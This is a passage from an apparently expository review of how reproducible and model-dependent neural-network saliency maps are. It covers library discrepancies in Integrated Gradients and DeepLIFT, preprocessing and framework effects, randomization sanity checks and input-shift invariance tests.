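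The audit measures what papers report, not whether their maps are wrong. A paper in the lower rows may still be reproducible if its authors released their code, and citing a software library narrows the options if the paper also names the layer. The three collections don't represent all research on vision transformers. A missing description matters more when a map is used for further computation. Most of the papers (135) used Grad-CAM only for illustrations, but 17 used it for quantitative analysis and 23 built it into a larger method, for example to outline objects. In those 40 papers, an unreported choice of tensor or layer could change the numerical results as well as the illustrations.

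## Running the same method in different software

Two analysts who agree on every setting can still get different saliency maps if they use different software. Most analysts call a library, such as Captum for PyTorch, instead of programming an attribution method themselves, and some use a package that calls the library for them. Each library or package has its own defaults and may rescale or combine the scores before returning them.

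### One network, two Integrated Gradients maps

In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of software matters when the network, input and declared settings stay the same. They searched GitHub for packages that explain time series and narrowed 750 results to six. They could run five attribution methods in more than one package with matching settings.

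The test model was a convolutional network that detects right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Each ECG has 12 channels, called leads, which record the same heartbeat from different positions on the body. The dataset had 3,316 recordings, half of them from healthy people, and the network reached a test accuracy of 97 percent.

The researchers computed Integrated Gradients for this network with TSInterpret, which calls Captum, and with SIGN-XAI2, which builds on Zennit. Both used a baseline of zeros and 50 steps. Over 443 test recordings, the two versions' maps had an average Spearman correlation of −0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and no recording had a correlation above 0.5. (The paper gives a 10 percent test split, which would be about 332 recordings, and doesn't explain the larger number.) The top 5 percent of scores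 had an average IoU of 0.26, about ten times the value expected by chance, so the maps shared some peaks despite the weak negative correlation between their overall rankings.

In the one example Peter and colleagues illustrate, the choice of software would have changed the medical reading. Right bundle branch block typically produces an M-shaped wave in lead V1, which the Zennit map marked and the Captum map didn't. A cardiologist would probably trust the Zennit map more, but that doesn't show which program computed Integrated Gradients correctly. Completeness would be a better check, but the paper doesn't report the sums of the scores needed to test it.

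The other four methods gave identical maps in different packages: Saliency (the input gradient), Occlusion, Deconvolution and Feature Ablation, which replaces one input value at a time and records the change in the output. Some of this agreement is weak evidence, because several of the six packages call Captum and so run the same code. SIGN-XAI2 doesn't offer Feature Ablation, so that result can't be a comparison with Zennit. The agreement on Saliency is more informative, because if the Captum-based and Zennit-based packages return the same gradients, both are using the same network and input. The differences in Integrated Gradients maps then probably come from a step that only that method uses.

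With only five methods to compare, Peter and colleagues point out, the results can't show how common such disagreements are.

### Possible causes

Peter and colleagues don't identify a cause. The two libraries' documentation suggests several hypotheses.

| Integrated Gradients | Captum | Zennit |
|---|---|---|
| Default baseline | Zeros | Zeros |
| Default number of steps | 50 | 20 |
| Points on the path | Gauss-Legendre rule | Discrete steps, rule not stated |
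| Multiplication by input minus baseline | Yes, unless switched off | Not stated |
| How the user selects an output | By its index | By a vector of weights |
| If the user selects nothing | Assumes a single output | Weights each output by its own value |

The choice of path points is an unlikely cause of the negative correlation. For f(x) = x² at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, the exact score is 1. Evaluating the gradient at the right-hand end of each of 50 equal steps gives 1.02, while the Gauss-Legendre rule, which uses unevenly spaced and weighted points, gives exactly 1. The trapezoidal rule, which a third library, Xplique, uses according to its *Integrated Gradients* page, also gives exactly 1. A real network's gradients are more jagged, so the gap could be larger, but all these rules approach the same integral as the number of steps grows.

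Multiplication by the input has a much larger effect. By default, Captum's code multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between input and baseline. Zennit's documentation describes the result only as the path integral of the gradients, so it is unclear whether Zennit multiplies too. An ECG signal swings above and below zero, so the multiplication changes the sign of many scores. Where the signal is −0.5 and the average gradient is 0.4, the score is −0.2 with multiplication and 0.4 without it. The agreement on Saliency is consistent with the hypothesis that Zennit omits this step, because a plain gradient has no such multiplication. The published example is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because multiplying by the input favours large waves such as the M, and the Zennit map marked the M.

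The libraries also differ in how they select the output to explain. Captum takes the index of a class. Zennit takes a vector with one weight per output, and Zennit's *Getting started* page selects a class by giving it a weight of 1 and all others 0. If the user supplies nothing, Zennit uses the outputs themselves as weights, as Zennit's *Using Attributors* page explains. For logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the gradient then becomes

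$$\sum_c z_c\,\nabla z_c,$$

which explains neither a single logit nor a probability. With logits of 3 and −2, for example, the map is three times the first logit's gradient minus twice the second's. In a network with one output, the weighting reverses every sign when the output is negative.

This default fits the ECG results poorly, though it could easily cause trouble in practice. If the network has a single logit that is roughly linear along the path, the Zennit map should be almost the same as Captum's for recordings with a positive output and nearly its negative for those with a negative output. The correlations would then fall into two groups, near 1 and near −1, but the reported correlations cluster around −0.14.

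TSInterpret, the package through which the user calls Captum, is another possible source of the disagreement. It normalizes scores and applies temporal saliency rescaling by default, according to the *TSR* page of its documentation, by FZI Forschungszentrum Informatik. As Peter and colleagues describe it, the rescaling computes one score for each time point and one for each lead by masking them individually, then multiplies the two. Every lead would therefore get the same pattern over time, only stronger or weaker, and an M that appears in only some leads would be hard to see. Peter and colleagues report the baseline and the number of steps, but not whether they left normalization and rescaling on. If they had left rescaling on for every method, however, Saliency and Occlusion should have disagreed too.

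A loss of signs fits the published numbers best. Suppose one program returns signed scores and the other returns their absolute values, and a share q of the signed scores is positive, regardless of their size. The expected Spearman correlation and the expected IoU of the top scores are then

$$\rho = 2q - 1, \qquad J = \frac{q}{2-q}.$$

A correlation of −0.14 implies that 43 percent of the scores are positive, which gives an IoU of 0.27, close to the reported 0.26. The formula for J assumes that Peter and colleagues selected the top 5 percent by signed value, not absolute value. Captum's code keeps the signs, so absolute values would have to come from a wrapper or a later step in the comparison.

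This is still a hypothesis, and other causes could produce similar numbers. Running Captum and Zennit on the same recording, without the two packages that wrap them, would test it in minutes.

### A normalization step in the wrong place

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) found a software discrepancy and traced its cause. They built small networks by hand so that they knew what a correct explanation should look like, then ran Captum's attribution methods on them.

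One of these networks was a linear layer followed by softmax. Some of its inputs, which Lee and colleagues call common features, added the same amount to every logit. This doesn't change the probabilities, so a map of the class prediction should give these inputs a score of zero. Lee and colleagues measured the mask error, the average squared score of the common features.

The original DeepLIFT paper by Shrikumar and colleagues recommends explaining the logits of a softmax classifier, then normalizing the scores by subtracting each input's average contribution to all the classes from its contribution to the class of interest. Suppose the logits are z₁ = 2a + c and z₂ = −a + c, with a = 1, c = 3 and a baseline of zeros. The contributions to z₁ are 2 for a and 3 for c. The averages across both logits are 0.5 for a and 3 for c, so the normalized scores for z₁ are 1.5 and 0. The score for c should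 be 0 because c adds the same amount to both logits and so does not affect the softmax output.

Captum's version applied the normalization when the user explained a softmax output and left it out when the user explained a logit, which is the reverse of the recommendation.

| Output explained | Normalization | Mask error |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax output, Captum's version | Yes | 62.9 |
| Logit, Captum's version | No | 0.991 |
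| Logit, as the DeepLIFT paper recommends | Yes | 0.000 |

The first error varied widely across the five trials, with a standard deviation of 80.5. The middle value isn't necessarily a mistake, because a common feature does raise the logit even though it doesn't affect the prediction. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both had an error of 0.000 on the same network, so the test wasn't too strict.

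The problem almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues replaced the handmade network with trained ones. Captum's default version of DeepLIFT had a mask error of only 0.002 on these networks, lower than the 0.006 for Integrated Gradients. Someone who tested only on trained networks would probably have missed the discrepancy. The researchers report no corrected release, so anyone using DeepLIFT in Captum should run the two-logit example on the installed version.

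### Rules that miss part of the network

Some attribution methods replace the ordinary derivative of a layer with a special rule, and the library has to find the layers to which the rule applies. In PyTorch, programmers can write a ReLU either as a module, which is a named component of the network, or as a plain function call. Both give the same predictions, but Zennit attaches its rules to modules. According to its *Getting started* page, SIGN-XAI2 therefore works only if the whole network, including the activation functions, consists of modules.

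In the earlier ReLU example, the inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10, and the gradients from the layer above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. Deconvolution ignores the inputs and passes back every positive gradient, so the layer below should receive 0.4, 1.1, 0 and 0. If the library misses the ReLU because the model calls it as a function, PyTorch uses the ordinary derivative and returns 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The user then gets a correct input gradient labelled as deconvolution, possibly without an error message.

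Methods that need only ordinary derivatives don't have this problem. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* tutorial uses a toy network whose ReLUs are all function calls, and PyTorch differentiates them correctly. Missed modules are therefore an unlikely cause of the ECG result, especially since Deconvolution, which does need a special rule, gave identical maps.

Two papers can cite the same package and still have used different implementations, because some packages call different libraries depending on the framework. TSInterpret uses Captum for PyTorch networks but tf-explain and SHAP for TensorFlow networks. One release of SIGN-XAI2 used Zennit plus its own code for PyTorch, and a modified version of iNNvestigate for TensorFlow.

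### Different preprocessing and weights

Two programs sometimes give different maps because the network or the input differs between them. For example, most software stores colours in the order red, green, blue, but networks that follow the conventions of Caffe, an older framework, take blue first. If an analyst gives such a network an image in the usual order, it processes a red ball as a blue one. The map may then be computed correctly, but for an image with the wrong colours.

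Swapping the colour channels by mistake is harder to notice in medical images. *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification and ACL Tear Detection* (Frees, Bolling and Bhagirath, 2025) used Caffe-style preprocessing for greyscale scans. All three channels of a greyscale image are equal, so swapping them changes nothing until the software subtracts a slightly different average from each one. The predictions may hardly change, and the mistake won't show up in the accuracy.

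Pretrained weights with the same name can also differ between frameworks. RadImageNet, the collection of radiology images, has separate published weights for TensorFlow and PyTorch. Frees and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen InceptionV3 in each framework to detect torn knee ligaments or classify breast lesions. The table shows the AUC on validation images.

| Task | Pretrained weights | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
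|---|---|---|---|
| Torn ligament | ImageNet | 0.819 | 0.778 |
| Torn ligament | RadImageNet | 0.833 | 0.746 |
| Breast lesion | ImageNet | 0.873 | 0.815 |
| Breast lesion | RadImageNet | 0.829 | 0.771 |

For the ligament task, RadImageNet weights would be the better choice in TensorFlow, but ImageNet weights would be better in PyTorch. The different RadImageNet weights can't fully explain the performance gap between the frameworks, because TensorFlow also performed better with ImageNet weights. Frees and colleagues acknowledge that they could not match every hidden default of the TensorFlow code. They didn't compare saliency maps across the frameworks, but maps from these networks would differ for the same reasons as maps from any two sets of pretrained weights.

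Converting the weights from one framework to another usually avoids this problem. In *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained seven networks in TensorFlow and used a conversion tool to move them to three other frameworks. Most of the converted networks had the same accuracy as the originals. The exception was a ResNet-20 for small photographs, whose accuracy fell from 82.66 to 74.35 percent when they moved it to CNTK, Microsoft's framework.

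Guo and colleagues then compared the two versions layer by layer on an image that the versions classified differently. After the first activation layer, a typical value was 2.50329142 in TensorFlow and 2.50329163 in CNTK. By the last layer, the logit for the first class was 5.76 in one version and 1.92 in the other. Guo and colleagues conclude that small differences in computation grew through the layers.

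Rounding alone is unlikely to explain such a large change, because a later hardware study found that Inception V3, a much deeper network, gives nearly identical probabilities on different processors. The cause seems more likely to be a layer that the two frameworks define differently or a mistake in the conversion. When Guo and colleagues moved the same ResNet-20 to web browsers, its accuracy fell to 77.08 percent in all three browsers they tried. They reported the problem, and the software's developers confirmed a bug. On phones, a ResNet-20's accuracy stayed within 0.04 percentage points of the original as long as the researchers didn't compress the weights.

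Equal accuracy also does not show that a converted model will produce the same saliency maps as the original. Conversion can leave every predicted class unchanged and still alter the logits or their gradients, so analysts should compare these directly.

### Random numbers and rounding

Two runs of the same program can also differ, and this variation is easy to mistake for a difference between libraries. One source is random sampling within the method, as in SmoothGrad. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Feature visualization not repeateable using torchcam for a CNN classifier*, a user classifying pictures of sawn timber got a completely different map on every run with Smooth Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM with the same kind of noise. Switching to plain Grad-CAM made the maps repeatable.

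This explanation is possible even though the user had set a random seed, because a seed fixes the whole sequence of random numbers, not the numbers used in each call. If the program sets the seed once and then computes two maps, the second map uses the next numbers in the sequence. To get the same map twice, the analyst has to reset the seed before each computation. The same applies to Gradient SHAP, which adds noise to the input and picks random points between baseline and input, according to Captum's *attribution algorithms* page. Even with equal seeds, two libraries may draw their random numbers in a different order, so a fair comparison of such methods needs enough samples to make the random variation small.

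The other source is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With the 32-bit numbers common in deep learning, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors and multi-core processors split sums into parts and may combine them in a different order.

*Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (Leventi-Peetz and Östreich, 2022) tested how much this affects Grad-CAM in TensorFlow, running two pretrained networks, Inception V3 and Xception, on several processors and graphics cards. For a photograph of a dog and a kitten, Inception V3 gave "cocker spaniel" a probability of 0.567626 on one machine and 0.567619 on another, and the Grad-CAM maps were the same. Input gradients may be a little more sensitive, because a rounding difference can switch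 a ReLU on or off when its input is almost exactly zero. But for a trained network, rounding differences are far too small to explain a disagreement like the one between the two ECG maps.

Training magnifies these differences. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich trained a small network to tell cats from dogs, fixing all the random seeds and switching on TensorFlow's deterministic operations. Repeated training on one machine gave identical weights, but training on two different machines gave completely different weights, with similar accuracies of 84.9 and 83.6 percent. One network classified a picture of a chow chow as a dog with a probability of 88 percent, while the other classified it as a cat with 76 percent. Their Grad-CAM maps also differed.

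A second network, a small version of Xception, was repeatable only on CPUs. Making it repeatable on a GPU required replacing one type of layer and removing the skip connections, which left little of the original design.

Training a model in another framework amounts to a new training run, even with the same seed and settings. Guo and colleagues trained VGG-16 with identical settings in four frameworks, and the accuracy ranged from 82.8 to 86.5 percent. A comparison of attribution libraries therefore has to use the same saved weights to isolate the effect of the attribution software.

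### How to locate a discrepancy

An analyst who gets two different maps can find the cause by first comparing the parts that should match exactly, then adding one step at a time.

1. Save the preprocessed input as an array and give the same array to both programs. Switch off dropout and other behaviour that belongs only to training.

2. Compare all the logits, not just the predicted class. If they differ by more than rounding error, the problem lies in the weights or the conversion. Comparing the outputs layer by layer, as Guo and colleagues did, shows where the difference begins.

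3. Run each program twice on the same input. If its own maps differ, fix the seed before each run or increase the number of samples.

4. Call the underlying libraries directly, without the packages around them, and compare the raw scores before any normalization or plotting.

5. Explain a linear model whose attributions are known. For f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ at the point (1, 2) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients should give 2 and −6. Common deviations produce recognizable results:

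| What the program does | Scores | Divided by the largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients as defined | 2, −6 | 0.33, −1 |
| Leaves out the multiplication by the input | 2, −3 | 0.67, −1 |
| Takes absolute values | 2, 6 | 0.33, 1 |
| Weights the gradient by the output | −4, 12 | −0.33, 1 |

6. Add the parts that a linear model lacks. The function x² tests the rule for placing points on the path, and a single ReLU, written once as a module and once as a function, tests whether the library finds it. The two-logit example with a common feature tests the treatment of softmax. This step is necessary because a linear model doesn't reveal every fault. Captum's DeepLIFT had no error on the purely linear network that Lee and colleagues built, and the misplaced normalization came to light only in their network with softmax.

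7. Return to the real network and compare the plain input gradient of one logit. If the gradients agree, compute Integrated Gradients with an explicit baseline, output and number of steps, and check in each program whether the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Dividing one map by the other, value by value, can then identify the remaining difference. A constant ratio means that only the scale differs, a ratio that equals the input points to a missing multiplication, and a ratio that switches between 1 and −1 points to lost signs.

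## Testing whether a map depends on the model

A perfectly reproducible map can be worthless as an explanation of a model. An edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, doesn't use a network, so its map of a photograph is the same for every network. It would get a perfect score in any comparison of seeds, architectures or software. Its map can also look like a good explanation, since objects have edges. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency methods produce maps that look strikingly similar to an edge detector's output.

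A saliency map should change when the model's computation changes and stay the same when it doesn't. Researchers can test the first requirement by randomizing the network's weights or training labels, and the second by shifting its inputs in a way that leaves every prediction unchanged.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Cascading randomization starts with a trained network and its map of one image. The tester gives the top layer, the one nearest the output, new random weights, recomputes the map for the same class and compares it with the original. The tester then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until every layer has been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps for an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, and for small networks trained on digits and clothing. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

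In the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images so that they no longer related to what the images showed. They then trained a new network until it got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right, which it could do only by memorizing them. The network did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

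| Method | After randomizing weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | Stays almost the same | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline of the object remains |

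The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The results were the same whichever layer the researchers randomized.

The label test matters most to people who use maps to learn about data. If a map of a CT scan stays the same after the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis. A change in the map is weaker evidence, because two networks trained on the correct labels also give different maps. Comparing the change with the usual variation between such networks would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of retraining.

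### How an untrained network marks edges

Adebayo and colleagues attribute the edge-like maps to the convolutional design. They analysed a network with a single filter, which slides over the image, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so all the pixels get the same gradient, which changes only at an edge, where the set of active ReLUs changes.

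The following example uses a row of six pixels and two random filters of width three, applied wherever the filter fits inside the row.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient, filter (1, −3, 1) | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, filter (−3, 1, 1) | 0 | −3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With the first filter, only the ReLU centred on pixel 3 is active, because 1 − 3 + 5 = 3 is positive and the other three sums are negative. Neither filter has learned anything, but both maps are zero at the ends of the row and largest around the jump in brightness. The maps have different signs at pixel 2, which taking absolute values would hide.

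### Disputes about the test

The first dispute was about signs. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly raised an objection about absolute values and shared zeros, and also replied that the total Integrated Gradients score fell towards zero as they randomized the network. Rescaling a heatmap to full brightness hides this fall.

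In response, the full paper reported correlations both with and without signs. It kept the warning about judging maps by eye, because a person could still make out the photographed bird in the Integrated Gradients map of a randomized network. The two positions are compatible because the signed scores depend on the weights, while a heatmap of their absolute values can mainly show the image.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of tasks. An MNIST picture contains nothing but a digit. If a random network's map highlights the digit and so does a trained network's, both maps can be reasonable, and their similarity says little about the method. They argue that the comparison should cover every task t that the image x could belong to:

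$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x),$$

where S is the saliency map, M_t the network trained on task t and M′ the random network. The difference may be close to zero for recognizing digits but large for another task.

To show this, they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and others to name either a digit or a shape drawn beside it. They also put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet18 to name the one from a particular group of classes. In their examples, the random network's map covered both pictures, while the trained network's covered only the relevant one, with both the input gradient and Guided Backpropagation.

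These examples refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. They give weaker support for using it on ordinary photographs, where its maps hardly changed, and the evidence is a few pictures judged by eye. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

A result from weather forecasting also suggests that the task matters. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compared a trained graph-based weather model with versions of it randomized with five seeds. Integrated Gradients did fairly well, contrary to its reputation, and so did gradient times input.

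### What randomizing the top layers leaves intact

Binder and colleagues questioned whether randomizing part of a network should completely change its saliency map. They write a partly randomized network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the randomized upper part. If a pixel does not affect φ(x), it cannot affect the network's output, whatever g is, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score before and after randomization.

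Regions with large activations in the last trained layer also usually dominate the output of the random layers above it. This follows from a theorem by Binder and colleagues. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group of the same size, and a neuron in the next layer has random weights centred on zero. If the large group's contribution is positive, the probability that the small group contributes at least as much is about 3 percent or less.

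Skip connections, which carry values around a layer unchanged, preserve even more. Randomizing one layer near the top of a ResNet-34 left its 1,000 logits correlated with their original values. The LRP map barely changed, as one would expect if the network's behaviour had barely changed.

This argument applies to the figures in *FedXCrop*, a November 2026 study of crop diseases. The study used 40 pictures from four apple classes and reported the Spearman correlation with the original map at each stage.

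| Randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map. That is possible, but SmoothGrad's correlation is high only while most of the trained features are still in place. Once the whole network is random, it is only 0.08 higher than Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM may react sooner because it weights each feature map by a single number computed from the layers above, and randomizing the classifier scrambles those weights immediately.

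Binder and colleagues also object to ranking methods by how much their maps change, since noisy maps have a low SSIM with almost anything. They compared the ranking with an occlusion test, in which they replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured the drop in the network's output. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, reversing the order from the randomization test. The occlusion test is also imperfect, because partly blurred photographs are unlike the training images. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only to check whether the weights have any effect on a map.

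Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomizes the model's layers from the bottom up. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. Noise that this averaging can remove therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

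Their other version drops the comparison of maps and measures how evenly the scores spread over a histogram, using the entropy ξ:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{map of random network}) - \xi(\text{map of trained network})}{\xi(\text{map of trained network})}.$$

A positive q means the map became more complex when the network lost its training. An edge detector correctly scores 0. But a method would also score 0 if its map turned into its own mirror image, because the histogram doesn't record where each value is in the map.

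Researchers in 2026 still used the original test, with varying precautions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) left out SSIM because of criticism by Binder's group, but ranked pixels by absolute value, which Sundararajan and Taly had criticized. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) used SSIM and randomized only the last three layers of a VGG16, treating the result as a supplementary diagnostic.

### Chest X-rays

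Arun and colleagues applied cascading randomization to the InceptionV3 networks from their retraining study. A method passed if randomizing the whole network changed its map more than switching to another patient's X-ray did. They set the threshold at the average SSIM between the trained network's maps for 50 random pairs of X-rays.

| Method | Collapsed lung, SSIM | Pass mark | Pneumonia, SSIM | Pass mark |
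|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567 | 0.501 | 0.324 | 0.600 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |

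Five methods failed the test on collapsed lungs, but only Integrated Gradients and XRAI failed on pneumonia. Some results were very close to the pass mark. Grad-CAM passed on collapsed lungs by 0.005, while the standard error of its pass mark is about 0.015 (50 pairs, standard deviation 0.106). Guided Backpropagation passed by 0.004, and only after the researchers had randomized the last layer in the sequence, so its pass is weak evidence against the failure that Adebayo's group found.

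Arun and colleagues also checked whether maps from the trained network located the abnormality better than maps from the random network. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients did significantly better with the random network, which had an AUC of 0.5 and so couldn't detect pneumonia. Both methods had passed the SSIM test on these images. XRAI had failed it, but its maps located the abnormality better with the trained network on both tasks, so they did depend on what the network had learned.

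### Shifting the input without changing the prediction

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, designed the converse test, in which the map should stay the same. They add a constant array m to every image and change the network so that it cancels the shift. A neuron in the first layer computes wᵀx + b, where w holds its weights and b is its bias. Replacing b with b − wᵀm gives

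$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b.$$

Every first-layer neuron produces the same value as before, so all later layers and the output stay the same too. The weights haven't changed and the same ReLUs are active, so the chain rule gives the same input gradient g. Gradient times input, however, changes from xᵢgᵢ to

$$(x_i + m_i)\,g_i = x_i g_i + m_i g_i.$$

The toy network 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 shows the effect. Suppose an image has one white pixel, with value 1, and one black pixel, with value 0. Subtracting 1 from every pixel makes white 0 and black −1, and the new bias is 1 − (−3 + 2) = 2.

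| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Output | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Input gradient | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

All the attribution moves from the white pixel to the black one, although the picture and the prediction are the same. Integrated Gradients avoids this if the baseline shifts with the images, because the shift then cancels in the difference between input and baseline. A baseline fixed at zero doesn't shift, so it represents black in one encoding and white in the other.

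Kindermans and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a three-layer network for handwritten digits, using pixel values encoded from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 0. The input gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both encodings, while gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different ones. SmoothGrad gave identical maps when the method whose maps it averaged did, and different maps otherwise.

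The shift can also make a chosen picture appear in the map. Under gradient times input, setting mᵢ = sᵢ/gᵢ − xᵢ gives pixel i any desired score sᵢ, wherever the gradient isn't zero. In the toy network, m = (−1, −5) produces scores of 0 and 10. The researchers used a hand-drawn cat as the desired map for a digit. When they instead added a checkerboard to every image, even Integrated Gradients with a uniform black baseline failed, because that baseline didn't contain the checkerboard.

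The input gradient passes the shift test but still depends on preprocessing. If someone doubles the scale of x₁ and halves its weight, the toy network's predictions stay the same, but its gradient changes from (3, −2) to (1.5, −2). Gradient times input doesn't change, because 2 × 1.5 = 3. ImageNet normalization both shifts and rescales the colours, so either method's map can depend on how the software encodes them. Guided Backpropagation also passes the shift test, so the test can't replace randomization.

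### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a related requirement for attribution methods, called implementation invariance. If two networks give equal outputs for all inputs, a method must give them identical maps. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) restates this as requiring the map to depend only on the mathematical function the network computes. Otherwise, the scores may reflect the network's architecture.

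The shifted networks don't violate this axiom, because a network and its shifted version give equal outputs for the same picture but not for the same array of numbers. For the array (1, 0), the toy network returns 4 and its shifted version returns 5. Integrated Gradients can therefore satisfy the axiom and still fail the shift test.

Gradients satisfy implementation invariance because a derivative belongs to the function, however the network computes it. The chain rule doesn't hold in general for DeepLIFT's ratios of differences. The counterexample that Sundararajan and colleagues constructed uses the functions

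$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The networks f and h both return 0 when x₁ is below 1, and their formulas agree when x₁ is above 1. At the point (3, 1), both return 1. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for f but gives 2 and −1 for h, because h's inner ReLU rises from 0 to 2 and its outer ReLU passes on the whole change.

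Grad-CAM doesn't satisfy the axiom either. Suppose one network averages each of its last feature maps over all cells, and a second network does the same after shifting every map one cell to the right, with the last column wrapping round to the first. The averages and outputs are identical, but the second network's heatmap is shifted by one cell.

The axiom compares two networks under one method, while comparing libraries involves one network and two programs, so it doesn't guarantee that two libraries will agree. It doesn't fix the baseline, the target output or the number of path steps, or ensure that both programs use the formula they name. The two programs that produced conflicting ECG maps could each satisfy the axiom if they computed different quantities from the same gradients.

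Even plain gradients can violate the axiom when software computes them. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its derivative is 1. But a program that sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 returns a gradient of 0 at x = 0. The axiom applies to exact functions and can fail for the code that differentiates them, although such exact zeros are uncommon inside trained networks.

### What a method can pass and still get wrong

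A method can pass both kinds of test and still highlight the wrong pixels. For example, a method could compute the input gradient and then rearrange its pixels in a fixed random order, the same for every network and image. The scrambled map depends entirely on the model, but its bright spots are in arbitrary places. The Spearman correlation between scrambled maps from before and after randomization is the same as for the original gradient. The scrambled map also stays the same when the inputs shift, and it satisfies implementation invariance.

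Real methods can have milder forms of this problem. Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests on photographs, but in the 2025 brain-scan experiments by Siegel and colleagues, it never ranked the putamen among its top three regions, although the network's predictions depended on that region. Passing the tests with one network and task doesn't guarantee a correct map with another.

Whether a map passes a randomization test can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer with a built-in explanation map. After full randomization, the cosine similarity with the original map was still 0.963, a clear failure by that measure. By two other measures, the map had changed substantially: the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the overlap of the top 10 percent was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps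 with mostly even, positive scores. For example, (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they rank the patches in opposite orders.

Good results on other evaluations don't establish that a map depends on the model. In *FedXCrop*, SmoothGrad pointed to the diseased part of the leaf more often than Grad-CAM did, but its maps depended less on the top layers. In *qZACH-ViT*, two methods scored well on input-perturbation tests, but their maps before and after randomization had cosine similarities close to 1, so the paper treats those scores with caution.

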